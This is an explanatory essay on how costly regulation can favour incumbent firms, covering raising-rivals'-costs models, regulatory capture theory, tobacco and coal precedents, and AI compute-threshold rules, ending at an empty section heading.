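# Regulation that raises rivals' costs: economic theory, three precedents and AI compute rules

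## How a rule can favour the firms it burdens: the terms of the question

Raising rivals' costs means gaining an advantage by raising competitors' costs more than one's own. Salop and Scheffman (1983) named the idea in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Many of the tactics they had in mind are private, such as a boycott or an exclusive deal with a supplier, but a government can produce the same result. They noted that a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the dominant firm. One reason an established firm (an incumbent) might welcome a rule that costs it money is that the rule may cost other firms more, including entrants trying to start selling in its market.

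Tobacco is a well-known case. In June 2009 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes. The law required large graphic warnings on packs, restricted marketing to young people and charged the tobacco companies fees to fund their own regulation. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported it. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation*, argued that even a perfect law would have benefited the company, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo, and with it the company's lead. They were critics of the law, but one of its provisions fits their argument. New tobacco products needed FDA approval before sale, while products already on the market in February 2007 did not.

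AI regulation has now raised a similar suspicion. Governments have adopted or proposed rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and some of the leading developers have supported the idea. Whether such rules would protect those developers from competition depends first on the kind of cost the rules create.

### Fixed, variable and sunk costs

Suppose two firms make the same product for $20 a unit. The small one makes a million units a year, for $20 million, and the large one makes 100 million, for $2 billion. A new rule then requires each firm to keep a safety team and file an annual report, which costs each $2 million a year. This compliance cost is fixed, meaning it does not grow with output. It adds 10% to the small firm's costs, or $2 a unit, and 0.1% to the large firm's, or two cents a unit. If some small firms close or never open, and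 the market price rises by five cents as a result, the large firm earns three cents more on each unit after paying for compliance. If it sells as much as before, its annual profit rises by $3 million.

If the rule had instead imposed a variable cost by requiring a 50-cent safety cap on every unit, both firms' costs would have risen by 2.5% and the larger firm would have gained no advantage from its size.

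This is why the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (2023), in *Competition assessment guidelines*, tells officials that high fixed costs are more likely than variable ones to become a barrier to entry, meaning anything that makes it hard for a new firm to start selling in a market. Its test is to compare the cost with the revenue a new firm could expect. *How the Better Regulation Framework promotes competition* (2026), a post by Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), goes further and says that fixed costs that do not scale with a firm's size "necessarily" weigh more on entrants than on existing firms. This is usually true, but "necessarily" is a little too strong, since an entrant can be a large firm from a neighbouring industry with more money than anyone already in the market.

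Some costs are also sunk, meaning that a firm cannot recover them if it leaves the market. An entrant might have to spend $10 million on specialised testing equipment with an even chance of failing. If it could resell the equipment for half the price if it failed, it would need to expect $15 million from success to break even on average. If the equipment had no resale value, it would need to expect $20 million. The incumbent does not face this gamble, because it has already spent the money and knows that its product sells. Delay adds to sunk costs, because a firm that waits a year for permission pays its staff for that year and earns nothing from the product.

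A rule can cost some firms more than others even when it is enforced evenly. This might be called compliance asymmetry, and firm size is only one source of it. A standard that existing firms already meet adds nothing to their costs, while newcomers must pay the full cost of meeting it. A rule that prescribes a particular technology favours firms that have already installed it, and favours the patent holder even more. Compliance asymmetry differs from enforcement asymmetry, in which the regulator applies a rule more strictly to some firms than to others.

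Any of these can raise concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The Competition and Markets Authority's guidelines give an invented example. Shoppers complain that their bottled water turned out to be filtered tap water, so a minister allows only mineral water from a spring to be bottled, although a clearer label would have dealt with the complaint. Sellers of filtered water leave the market, and the remaining spring-water firms may have enough power to raise prices. People who were happy with the cheaper filtered water can no longer buy it.

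### What compute is and why governments regulate by it

In AI, "compute" can mean chips or the amount of calculation they perform. Compute thresholds use the second meaning. A developer trains a model by passing data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Thresholds in current debates include 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, while ten thousand such chips working together with no loss of efficiency would need less than twelve days.

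A regulator cares about what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon. But developers can test for that reliably only once the model exists, testers use different methods, and no test can show for certain that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Compute is a cruder measure, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it afterwards because the companies that rent out chips already bill by the hour. It also tracks ability fairly well, and the research group Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy.

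For competition, the most important advantage of a compute threshold is that large amounts of compute are expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that developing GPT-4, a 2023 model, cost well over $100 million. A high threshold therefore does not apply to universities and small companies. In this respect it resembles size tiering, which sets heavier duties for larger firms and lighter ones, or none, for smaller firms.

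Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, though. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and improvements made after the main training run can help as much as a five- to thirty-fold increase in training compute. Some specialised biology models could be dangerous at a tiny fraction of the compute. The price of compute also keeps falling, so a fixed threshold will cover more developers over time, including poorer ones.

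A threshold that spares small firms may not spare entrants, because a startup has to cross it to challenge the leaders. For a company making its first $100 million training run, the $2 million bill calculated earlier would add 2% to the cost. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the same bill would be about 0.005% of a year's spending. The entrant bears a proportionally larger burden in this example, but 2% may not deter a company that can raise the first $100 million.

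### The main kinds of compute rule

The most common kind of rule requires developers above a threshold to report and test. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations, and requires evaluations, incident reports and protection against theft. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reporting above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it. Proposals in Congress would add outside audits. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Its duties vary with the size of the developer, Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared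 committee by mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, but none had reached the House floor. The costs of complying with such rules are mostly fixed, since an audit takes much the same work whether a model has a thousand users or a billion.

Under pre-market approval, a developer must get a regulator's consent before releasing a model. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed a framework that would require a licence to deploy models above a compute threshold. A September 2026 draft from Senate negotiators comes close to this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft as giving the federal government the power to stop a release. A power to block is milder than a duty to obtain consent if developers may release a model unless the government objects. Either rule puts sunk costs at risk, because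 the developer has already paid for the training run by the time the regulator refuses.

Other rules fall on the companies that sell or rent out chips. Biden's order included "know-your-customer" duties, under which US cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, would have had to check who their foreign customers were and report certain large training runs. Export controls place a similar burden on chip sellers by requiring licences for sales to some foreign buyers. Such rules affect developers indirectly, and perhaps unevenly, because a startup usually rents its chips, while a large company may own the data centre. A small cloud company also has fewer customers to spread the cost of the checks across.

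### Effect, intent and welfare

In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks, whom President Trump had picked as an adviser on AI, attacked a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his post, which called the bill "Anthropic-written" and said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The first phrase is a claim about authorship that invites the reader to infer a motive, and the second is a prediction about the bill's effect. Together they suggest that the public would lose, but each of these three claims could be true without the others.

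The claim about effect is that a rule favours incumbents, whether or not anyone intended it to. People who are equally worried about startups disagree about this. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argues that compute thresholds are unlikely to shield small developers. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that regulation without them would punish startups and entrench incumbents. Both are forecasts, and settling the question would require data on compliance costs for firms of different sizes, and on entry, exit and prices before and after the rule. The RPC recommends comparing these data with those from an industry or region that the rule did not affect. This is sensible because a market that was already concentrating will continue to do so under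 almost any law.

Intent is harder to establish. The usual charge is regulatory capture, which means that a regulator or law has come to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, make intent part of the definition, requiring that the shift come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They call an industry's gain alone "deeply insufficient" as proof, since it may be an accident or a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. They want evidence that firms knowingly pushed for the change and plausibly caused a good part of it. Internal memos and lobbying records from before the rule are the natural places to look.

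Even good documents can reveal mixed motives. Glantz and colleagues cited company papers showing that Philip Morris had planned for FDA regulation for more than a decade. The papers suggest that, besides anything it stood to gain over its rivals, the company hoped to shift legal liability for the harms of smoking and was campaigning to repair its reputation. An AI developer that drafts a safety bill may likewise fear the technology, want an advantage over competitors, or both.

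The claim about welfare is that the public is worse off, which requires a standard of comparison. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested taking the public interest to be what Congress wrote into statute and asking whether policy has moved away from it. The CMA, the British competition authority, looks more at the consequences for consumers than at the overall amount of regulation. Under either standard, somebody has to weigh the harm that a rule prevents against higher prices and the products that never appear. A rule can fail the first two tests and pass this one. Carpenter and Moss call capture "weak" when an industry has bent a rule to its advantage but the public is still better off than with no rule, and "strong" when the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or completely replaced. Cigarettes show how much the answers to these questions can differ. If the 2009 law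 did weaken competition and make smoking more expensive, it hurt smokers as customers but quite possibly improved their health.

Compute rules are too new to have produced much evidence of these kinds, so both sides argue from older industries. Drugs are a precedent because no company may market a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it, and licensing proposals for AI would copy that arrangement. Nuclear reactors need a licence before anyone builds or runs them, and their regulators, like many people who want AI rules, worry most about rare accidents with enormous consequences. Banks are a precedent because US law after the 2008 financial crisis set heavier duties for banks above certain sizes, so researchers can study what firms do near a threshold.

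## Economic models of when a costly rule pays the firms that bear it

In the earlier example, the large firm gained from a $2 million compliance bill only because the market price rose by five cents, which was an assumption. In a real market, the price might rise by more, by less or not at all. Since the 1960s, economists have built models to work out when an industry-wide cost raises the price enough to repay some of the firms that bear it. One of the first models came out of a lawsuit over coal miners' wages.

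### Why a coal company might want higher wages

A national wage agreement of 1950 required American coal operators to pay royalties into the miners' welfare and retirement fund. When the fund's trustees sued the partners in one mining company for royalties, the partners filed their own claim. They alleged that the trustees, the union and certain large operators had conspired to monopolise the trade, according to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). Small producers made the allegation in more detail in *Ramsey v. United Mine Workers of America*. They said the union set each wage increase at what the major companies could absorb by buying machines, knowing that the smaller companies could not pay and would "fall by the wayside". *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington et al*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE, records that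 the Supreme Court reversed the lower court's ruling against the union in the first case and sent it back.

The economist Oliver Williamson explained why a company might want to pay its own workers more in a 1968 article on the case, *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry*. The large mines had more machinery and used less labour per ton, so the same raise for every miner added less to their cost per ton. Suppose a mechanised mine needs one hour of labour per ton and a small mine needs three. A raise of $1 an hour then adds $1 to the cost of a ton at the mechanised mine and $3 at the small one. If the small mines cut production and the price of coal rises by $2 a ton, the mechanised mine earns an extra $1 on every ton.

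The difference in labour makes the strategy easier but may not be essential. A later paper, *A strategic approach to wage rates as barrier to entry*, treated the problem as a game between an incumbent and an entrant, and found that high wages could keep the entrant out even when both firms used the same technology.

### When the price rises by more than the firm's own costs

Salop and Scheffman turned this argument into a general condition. Their market has one large "dominant firm" and a "fringe" of small ones. The small firms take the market price as given, and each expands until its marginal cost, the cost of making its last unit, equals that price. The dominant firm serves the remaining customers, whose demand is called its residual demand.

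Suppose a rule raises every firm's costs. At any given price the small firms produce less, which leaves more customers for the dominant firm, so it can sell as much as before at a higher price. Its profit is its output multiplied by the gap between price and average cost. The rule therefore raises its profit if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost. The firm can often earn more by changing its output, so it may gain from the rule even when this condition fails.

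How far does the price rise? Suppose the small firms' marginal cost goes up by $1. At the old price, they cut output as much as they would have if the price had fallen by $1. The shortage then pushes the price up until the customers who give up, plus the extra output that the higher price draws from the small firms, make up for the cut. Written out, the price rises by a fraction *k* of the increase in the small firms' marginal cost:

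*k* = (1 − *s*)*f* / [(1 − *s*)*f* + *d*]

Here *s* is the dominant firm's market share, *f* is the percentage by which the small firms' output grows when the price rises by 1%, and *d* is the percentage by which total demand falls. The rule pays the dominant firm if *k* times the rise in the small firms' marginal cost exceeds the rise in the dominant firm's average cost.

Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, *f* is 2 and *d* is 0.5. Then *k* is about 0.62, so a rule that adds $1 to the small firms' marginal cost raises the price by 62 cents. The dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than 62 cents. The price would rise by only 29 cents if customers were more willing to leave, with *d* at 2. It would also rise by 29 cents if *d* stayed at 0.5 but the dominant firm had 90% of the market, because the small firms would have so little output to lose.

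A rule that raises small firms' costs can benefit them as well as the dominant firm. In an example adapted from *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), customers buy 9 minus the price, the dominant firm has no production costs, and the small firms can make any amount at a cost of 1 per unit. Their presence keeps the price at 1, although they sell nothing, and the dominant firm sells 8 units for a profit of 8. A rule then makes each extra unit cost the small firms more than the last, so the quantity they supply equals the price minus 1. The dominant firm now maximizes its profit at a price of 2.50, selling 5 units and making 12.50. The small firms sell 1.5 units at a profit, and only the customers lose. The outcome resembles a cartel more than an attack on rivals, and it suggests that opposition from small firms is a poor test of whether a rule restricts competition.

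Salop and Scheffman showed that a costly rule can lower the price if it makes the small firms more responsive to price. They also showed that the total gain to firms and customers can rise if production moves from high-cost small firms to a low-cost large one. But whenever the price rises, customers are worse off, apart from any benefit the rule was meant to bring them.

### Why raising costs is more credible than cutting prices

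The older theory of how a big firm might drive out small ones was predatory pricing, in which it sells below cost until they quit and then raises its price. But if a firm selling 60 units and a firm selling 10 both lose $1 a unit, the predator loses six times as much as its victim. It also bears those losses now in the hope of higher profits later, and rivals who know this may wait it out.

Raising rivals' costs avoids most of the difficulties of predatory pricing. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that a rival with higher costs cuts its output straight away, so the dominant firm can profit at once, even if the rival stays in business. The dominant firm does not need large financial reserves. It may also be able to make the change hard to undo, which gives rivals less reason to hold out. A statute is harder to undo than most business tactics, since repealing one can take years.

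The strategy does not require a dominant firm. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) gave the example of taxi owners, none of whom controls the fare. As a group, the owners will probably earn more if the city cuts its bus service and no new taxis appear.

Krattenmaker and Salop proposed a two-step test for courts to use in antitrust law, the American law of competition. The court first asks whether a firm's conduct unavoidably and significantly raises its competitors' costs. If so, it asks whether the higher costs let the firm raise its own price above the competitive level. The second step is needed because a firm can hurt a competitor without hurting competition. In their illustration, one of 25 makers of wooden matches persuades two suppliers not to sell paper clips to a rival maker. The rival can probably buy clips elsewhere or use staples. Even if its costs rise,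 the first firm still faces competition from 23 other makers of wooden matches and from paper matches.

How much a cost increase matters depends on the share of total costs it affects. Krattenmaker and Salop noted that shutting rivals out of shops can raise the price of shoes four times as much when shops account for 40% of the cost of selling shoes as when they account for 10%. Similarly, a reporting duty that doubles a firm's paperwork costs raises its total costs by only 0.5% if paperwork was 0.5% of the total.

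Their article was mainly about private contracts with suppliers, but they thought government processes might make exclusion easier, for instance when a trade association gets licensing costs imposed on its members' rivals. Many small firms can act together this way without an agreement that looks like a cartel. For such cases they suggested measuring the share of the industry's capacity whose costs had risen.

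They also pointed out a gap in the dominant-firm model. The price in that model depends on the small firms' marginal cost, so a fixed cost affects the price only if it is large enough to make some firms leave or to stop them expanding in a growing market. The distinction between fixed and marginal costs hardly matters for a firm that has not yet entered, because it can avoid both by staying out.

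### How a fixed cost can pay the firm that bears it

William Rogerson's 1984 note modelled an incumbent that chooses its output before anyone else. According to the summary in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015), potential entrants treat that output as given, and the incumbent can profitably keep them out by raising fixed costs.

A rule that raises every firm's fixed cost can increase an incumbent's profit by making entry less attractive. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, each unit costs 10 to make, and every firm has a fixed cost of 100. To make entry unprofitable, the incumbent has to produce 70 units, which brings the price down to 30 and gives it a net profit of 1,300. If a rule raises every firm's fixed cost to 225, the incumbent can keep rivals out with only 60 units. The price rises to 40 and the incumbent's net profit to 1,575, a gain of 275 after paying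 the extra 125 in fixed costs. With these numbers, the incumbent's profit peaks at a fixed cost of 324. Beyond that, the added fixed cost exceeds the gain from charging a higher price.

The argument depends on the entrant believing that the incumbent would keep producing 60 units after entry, but an incumbent facing a real competitor might prefer to cut back. Bagwell and Ramey (1996), in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, found that avoidable fixed costs can even favour the entrant. In their model, an entrant can build so much capacity that the incumbent does better to leave, and the entrant's relative advantage grows as fixed costs rise.

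Hviid and Olczak studied a market with several existing firms, none of which moves first. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. With the same demand and unit cost of 10 as before, each of *n* firms produces 90/(*n* + 1) units and sells each one for 90/(*n* + 1) more than its unit cost. Its profit before fixed costs is therefore (90/(*n* + 1))².

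With four firms, each firm's profit before fixed costs is 18 × 18, or 324. If the fixed cost is 300, each firm nets 24. A fifth firm would reduce that profit to 225 per firm, which would not cover the fixed cost, so it stays out.

Now a rule adds the same 150 to every firm's fixed cost, for a total of 450. With four firms in the market, each earns 324 before fixed costs, which is not enough to cover them, so one leaves. The remaining three each earn 506.25 before fixed costs and 56.25 after, more than twice their profit before the rule. Total output falls from 72 to 67.5, and the price rises from 28 to 32.50.

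A milder rule would have done them no good. If it had added only 20, all four firms would have stayed, the price would not have changed and each firm's net profit would have dropped to 4. The effect comes in jumps:

| Fixed cost added by the rule | Firms left | Price | Net profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 28.00 | 24.00 |
| 20 | 4 | 28.00 | 4.00 |
| 150 | 3 | 32.50 | 56.25 |
| 190 | 3 | 32.50 | 16.25 |
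| 210 | 2 | 40.00 | 390.00 |
| 650 | 1 | 55.00 | 1,075.00 |

Hviid and Olczak pointed out that a firm that could choose the size of the burden would keep raising it until it was the only firm left in the market. A firm that can only support or oppose a particular bill has a harder decision, because in this market a burden of 150 helps the surviving firms and a burden of 190 hurts them.

Hviid and Olczak proved more generally that a rule just costly enough to remove one firm always raises the others' profits if profit per firm is convex in the number of firms, meaning that each departure helps the remaining firms more than the one before it. In the example, going from five firms to four raises each firm's profit before fixed costs by 99, and going from four to three raises it by 182.25. Before the rule, each of the four firms earns at most 99 after fixed costs, because otherwise a fifth would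 have entered. After a rule that only just removes the fourth firm, each survivor earns about 182 after fixed costs. The condition holds in most standard models of competition among a few firms, because each departure increases total profits and leaves fewer firms to share them.

A firm may therefore support a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals. In this example, an extra cost of 24 is enough to drive one of the four firms out of the market, and a surviving firm would make a net gain even if the rule cost it 180.

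Customers in this market lose about 314 from the rule that adds 150, because they pay more and buy less, while the firms together gain about 73. The rule's benefits to the public would therefore have to exceed a total loss of about 241. This loss comes from the 450 that the surviving firms spend on compliance, not from the loss of a competitor. If the fourth firm had disappeared without the rule, customers and firms together would have gained about 209, because the saving of its 300 in fixed costs would have more than made up for the weaker competition, although customers would still have been worse off.

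### A rule of thumb for the number of firms

The same model gives a quick estimate of how many firms a fixed cost will remove. Let *M* be the size of the market, where *M* = 2 means twice as many customers with the same tastes, and let *F* be the fixed cost. Firms enter until the next one would lose money, so the last to enter roughly breaks even:

*M* × (90/(*n* + 1))² = *F*

Rearranging gives *n* + 1 = 90 × √(*M*/*F*), so the number of firms plus one is proportional to the square root of the ratio of market size to fixed cost. A 3% rise in fixed cost reduces *n* + 1 by about 1.5%, and the 50% rise in the worked example reduces it by about 18%.

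The square root makes the number of firms less sensitive to compliance costs. A rule has to quadruple the fixed cost to cut *n* + 1 in half. The effect depends on the size of the compliance cost relative to the other fixed costs of being in the business. However, the formula doesn't account for firms coming in whole numbers. A 3% increase in the fixed cost usually removes no firms from a market of four, but it might remove one that was already close to breaking even.

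### Changing the assumptions

The worked example assumes that demand does not grow, that anyone who could cover the costs can enter, and that the firms are identical and few. With a hundred times as many customers, the market would support 50 firms before the rule and 41 after it, and each survivor's net profit would fall from about 11.40 to 9.20. Losing one competitor out of 50 hardly affects the price, and new firms would enter if profits rose much above zero. A fixed cost is therefore more likely to raise the profits of the firms that bear it when there are few of them.

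If the firms are identical, the model also doesn't determine which one leaves. Hviid and Olczak reasoned that a firm that lobbied for higher costs must plan to stay, since it would have done better under the old rules than by raising its own costs and then quitting. Its rivals should therefore conclude that one of them has to leave. This argument is plausible if one firm lobbied, but less so if all four did. But even a firm that gave itself only a three-in-four chance of surviving might favour the rule, because its expected profit would be about 42, compared with a certain 24 without it.

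Hviid and Olczak found that when firms' unit costs differ, a less efficient firm can use this strategy to remove a more efficient rival, provided the gap is not too large. In the market above, a firm with a unit cost of 14 could just about profit from driving out a rival with a unit cost of 6. The result depends on the rival believing that the less efficient firm is committed to staying.

Sunk costs can delay exit. The example assumes that a firm avoids the fixed cost of 300 by closing. If the firms have instead already spent it on plants with no resale value, each still earns 324 a year before fixed costs, and complying with the rule takes 150 of that. All four stay, because an income of 174 is better than nothing, even though it does not repay what they spent. The price remains at 28, and each incumbent is 150 a year worse off until the plants wear out. Hviid and Olczak also mention the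 possibility that firms stuck in a loss-making market may start to cooperate on prices. They cite a 2004 laboratory experiment by Yvonne Durham and colleagues, in which participants facing large fixed costs used their prices to signal to one another in an attempt to soften competition.

Growing demand can hide the effect of a rule. Suppose a rule adds 150 to each firm's fixed cost, and the number of customers then grows to two and a half times its original level. The market will support five firms, up from four, and the price will fall from 28 to 25. An observer would see entry and lower prices and might conclude that the rule was harmless. Without the rule, the market would have had seven firms and a price of 21.25, and the incumbents would have netted about 16 each, compared with 112.50 under the rule. If the rule exempted existing firms, as the tobacco law exempted cigarettes already on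 sale, they would net 262.50 each. In a market that is not growing, the exemption would not protect them from new competitors, because a fifth firm would not have entered even without the rule.

A close substitute from outside the industry limits the price but does not necessarily save the smaller firms. Suppose customers can buy something just as good for 28. Three firms could then no longer charge 32.50, and at 28 each would earn at most 432 before fixed costs, which is less than the new fixed costs of 450. A second firm would leave, and the remaining two would share the same sales and net 198 each. Customers would pay no more than before, but the industry would still shrink from four firms to two.

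Free entry can also eliminate the gains without bringing the price back down. Langenfeld and Morris (1990), in *Rent Increasing Costs*, studied a trade group of many small, identical firms that adopts rules making each extra unit more expensive to produce than the last. In their example, 76 firms initially sell at a price of 62 and earn only a normal return. The group's restrictions raise the price to 75, and the resulting profits attract new firms. The group then tightens its rules again, and the market settles at 104 firms charging 75 and again earning only a normal return. The group would now resist repeal, because 104 firms with lower costs would produce so much that the price would fall below 62 and many of them would have to close. This outcome depends on newcomers having to join the group and follow its rules, since firms outside it would have lower costs and could undercut it. A government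 can prevent this by making the rules compulsory.

### How often does this happen?

Critics of the theory have mostly accepted its logic but doubted its relevance in practice. Coate and Kleit, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the agencies that enforce US antitrust law, called raising rivals' costs theoretically valid but its practical uses "extremely limited". They examined two well-known cases and found that the facts did not fit the theory in either. According to the American Antitrust Institute's *Restoring Monopoly and Exclusion as Core Competition Concerns* (2018), conservative scholars now accept the theoretical insights but still question their practical importance. Krattenmaker and Salop themselves thought that exclusionary contracts would not pay in most industries, because new firms can enter too easily or there are too many competitors.

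One reason to doubt the theory is that the targeted rivals can make counteroffers. Boudreaux (1990), in *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, imagined Tropicana trying to buy up all the juiciest oranges. The growers would have reason to tell Minute Maid, which would make its own offer. If Tropicana offered a supplier $50 a unit not to sell to its rivals, the rivals could offer $51 to shut out Tropicana. Even if one juice maker eventually won, it would have bid away its profits to the growers.

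Krattenmaker and Salop had argued that the bidding favors the would-be monopolist, because part of its gain would come from consumers, who are too scattered to bid. The worked example partly supports them. Before fixed costs, a firm earns 900 with one competitor and 2,025 with none, so it would pay up to 1,125 to remove its rival, while the rival would pay at most 900 to stay. Boudreaux replies that the rival could also bid for the monopoly, but that would change only who receives the profits. Juice buyers would pay the monopoly price whether the profits went to Tropicana or the growers.

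The objection is weaker for regulation because Boudreaux was writing about private contracts, and a company cannot escape a licensing law by switching suppliers. Existing rivals can lobby against the law, which is a kind of counterbid, but firms that do not exist yet cannot. The strategy may also cost little. According to a speech on "cheap exclusion" published by the Justice Department, most, if not all, of the FTC's recent exclusion cases involved conduct that carried little cost or risk for the firm responsible.

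Some of the theory's critics have made a similar argument about the courts. Snyder and Kauper's *Misuse of the Antitrust Laws* lists the legal scholars Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook among those who argue that private antitrust suits can subvert competition. A company may sue simply to burden a rival with legal costs. Posner and Easterbrook were prominent critics of the older case law on exclusion, so even people who doubt that firms can exclude each other by contract seem to find it plausible that they do so through the state.

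*Exclusion and Efficiency* (Liebeler, 1987) argued that higher costs for rivals and higher prices are poor evidence of wrongdoing, a problem that applies to regulation as much as to contracts. Both can result from an improvement in quality, and both result from ordinary property rights, since Ford's costs would be lower if it could use General Motors' factories for free. Liebeler accepted that exclusion had occurred. In the late 1870s, Standard Oil policed a cartel of three railroads by moving its shipments away from any that cut its rates, and in return it received a rebate even on its competitors' oil. But he thought the existing law against price-fixing could deal with such cases.

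A safety standard presents the same difficulty, because one that improves a product can raise its price and close the firms that cannot meet it, and so can one that only protects incumbents. Krattenmaker and Salop would have required a company defending an exclusionary contract to prove specific savings that outweighed the harm. The equivalent for a regulation would be to show what danger it prevents, which the models do not address. They do give reason to be careful about what industry says in a regulation's favour. Hviid and Olczak warned officials that firms supporting a costly rule may appear public-spirited when they expect fewer competitors.

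## Capture theory and how to tell capture from neutral regulation

A firm's desire for a costly rule does not explain why a legislature would pass it, since the customers who lose usually outnumber the owners who gain. The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something politicians supply and industries buy with votes and money. He concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for its benefit.

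### What an industry can want from the state

According to Stigler, an industry can ask the state for four things. The first is money, such as the $1.5 billion in air-mail subsidies that US airlines collected up to 1968. The second is a barrier to new competitors. The third is regulation that holds back substitutes for its product or promotes goods used with it. Butter makers, for example, want less margarine and more bread. The fourth is price fixing by the government, which is useful when an industry has too many firms to run its own cartel.

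Stigler thought that most industries would rather control entry than receive cash. By his figures, US quotas on imported oil cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, while the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But anyone who opened a new refinery could have claimed a share of that cash.

Rasmusen and Zupan (1991), in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, explored this choice with a numerical example. A monopolist makes a product for 2 a unit, sells it for 6 and earns a profit of 8. Ten rivals with the same costs are about to enter, and the monopolist can pay the government for a policy. If the government does nothing, competition drives the price down to 2 and the profit to zero. A subsidy of 1 a unit doesn't help the monopolist, because competition then drives the price down to 1 and the whole subsidy goes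 to customers. Government purchases don't help either, because the entrants supply the extra units at cost. A price floor saves a little of the monopolist's profit, and a ban on entry saves all of it.

| Policy | Price | Incumbent's profit | Customers' gain | Cost to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Subsidy of 1 a unit | 1 | 0 | 20.3 | 4.5 |
| Government buys one unit | 2 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
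| Price floor of 6 | 6 | 0.7 | 4 | 0 |
| Ban on entry | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The price floor disappoints the incumbent because eleven firms now share the sales it used to have to itself. The ban on entry is also politically attractive because the Treasury pays only for its administration.

### Why a small group can outbid a large one

The oil quotas cost some 200 million Americans an average of about $25 each per year. For most voters, learning about the quotas and campaigning against them would have been more trouble than that was worth. They also could not vote on the quotas separately, because elections are infrequent and each covers hundreds of issues. But a refiner with millions of dollars at stake had a strong reason to hire lobbyists and contribute to campaigns. Refiners had a free-rider problem, since a firm that contributed nothing would still benefit, but Stigler conjectured that more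 concentrated industries can spend more on getting legislation.

He did not think the largest firms always gained the most from regulation. In 1959, the smallest refiners received oil quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest received 3.8%. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so an industry can capture a rule without its largest firms benefiting most.

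Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, argued that even a favoured industry will get less than a perfect cartel would. In his model, a politician wins votes from producers when profits rise and loses votes from consumers when prices rise. In a market like the earlier ones, where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make, a cartel would charge 55 and earn 2,025. If the government made it charge 54 instead, the industry would lose 1 and its customers would gain 45.50. Almost any politician would make that trade, and would keep cutting the price until a further cut would lose as many votes from producers as it gained from consumers. If the politician gave a dollar of profit twice the weight of a dollar gained by customers, the price would settle at 40 and the industry would earn 1,800.

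In this model, capture is a matter of degree. An industry can get most of what it wants and still have real grounds to complain, so a few concessions to consumers do not show that a rule is free of capture.

In *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, a working paper for the FTC, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) asked what happens when the firms that would lose from a rule can bid against it. They left consumers out because they assumed organising them would cost too much. Suppose a rule would earn the leading firms $10 million and cost smaller existing firms $12 million. The smaller firms would be willing to outspend the leaders, and the rule would fail. If the leaders rewrote it to exempt every existing firm and burden only newcomers, it might earn them just $8 million, but no firm already in the market would have a reason to fight it. Potential entrants would not bid much,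 because they have not yet built anything and have little profit to lose. Salop and colleagues therefore call keeping entrants out a "better buy" than hurting established rivals.

These theories explain how an industry influences a rule better than they explain why the rule exists. In an essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a 2022 collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Peltzman accepted that industries often oppose new regulation, as they did the New Deal's labour reforms, and only later shape how it works.

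He also described how a captured arrangement can collapse. In 1971 he was on a White House committee that wanted more competition in trucking and railways. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the committee to drop the idea because truckers and their union were frightening members in most districts, and the committee did. A few years later, as president, Ford asked for a deregulation bill within 18 months. By then inflation had made falling freight prices politically valuable, and the failed Penn Central railway was costing the government billions. Within five years of Ford's request, Congress enacted everything on the committee's 1971 list.

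### Bootleggers and Baptists

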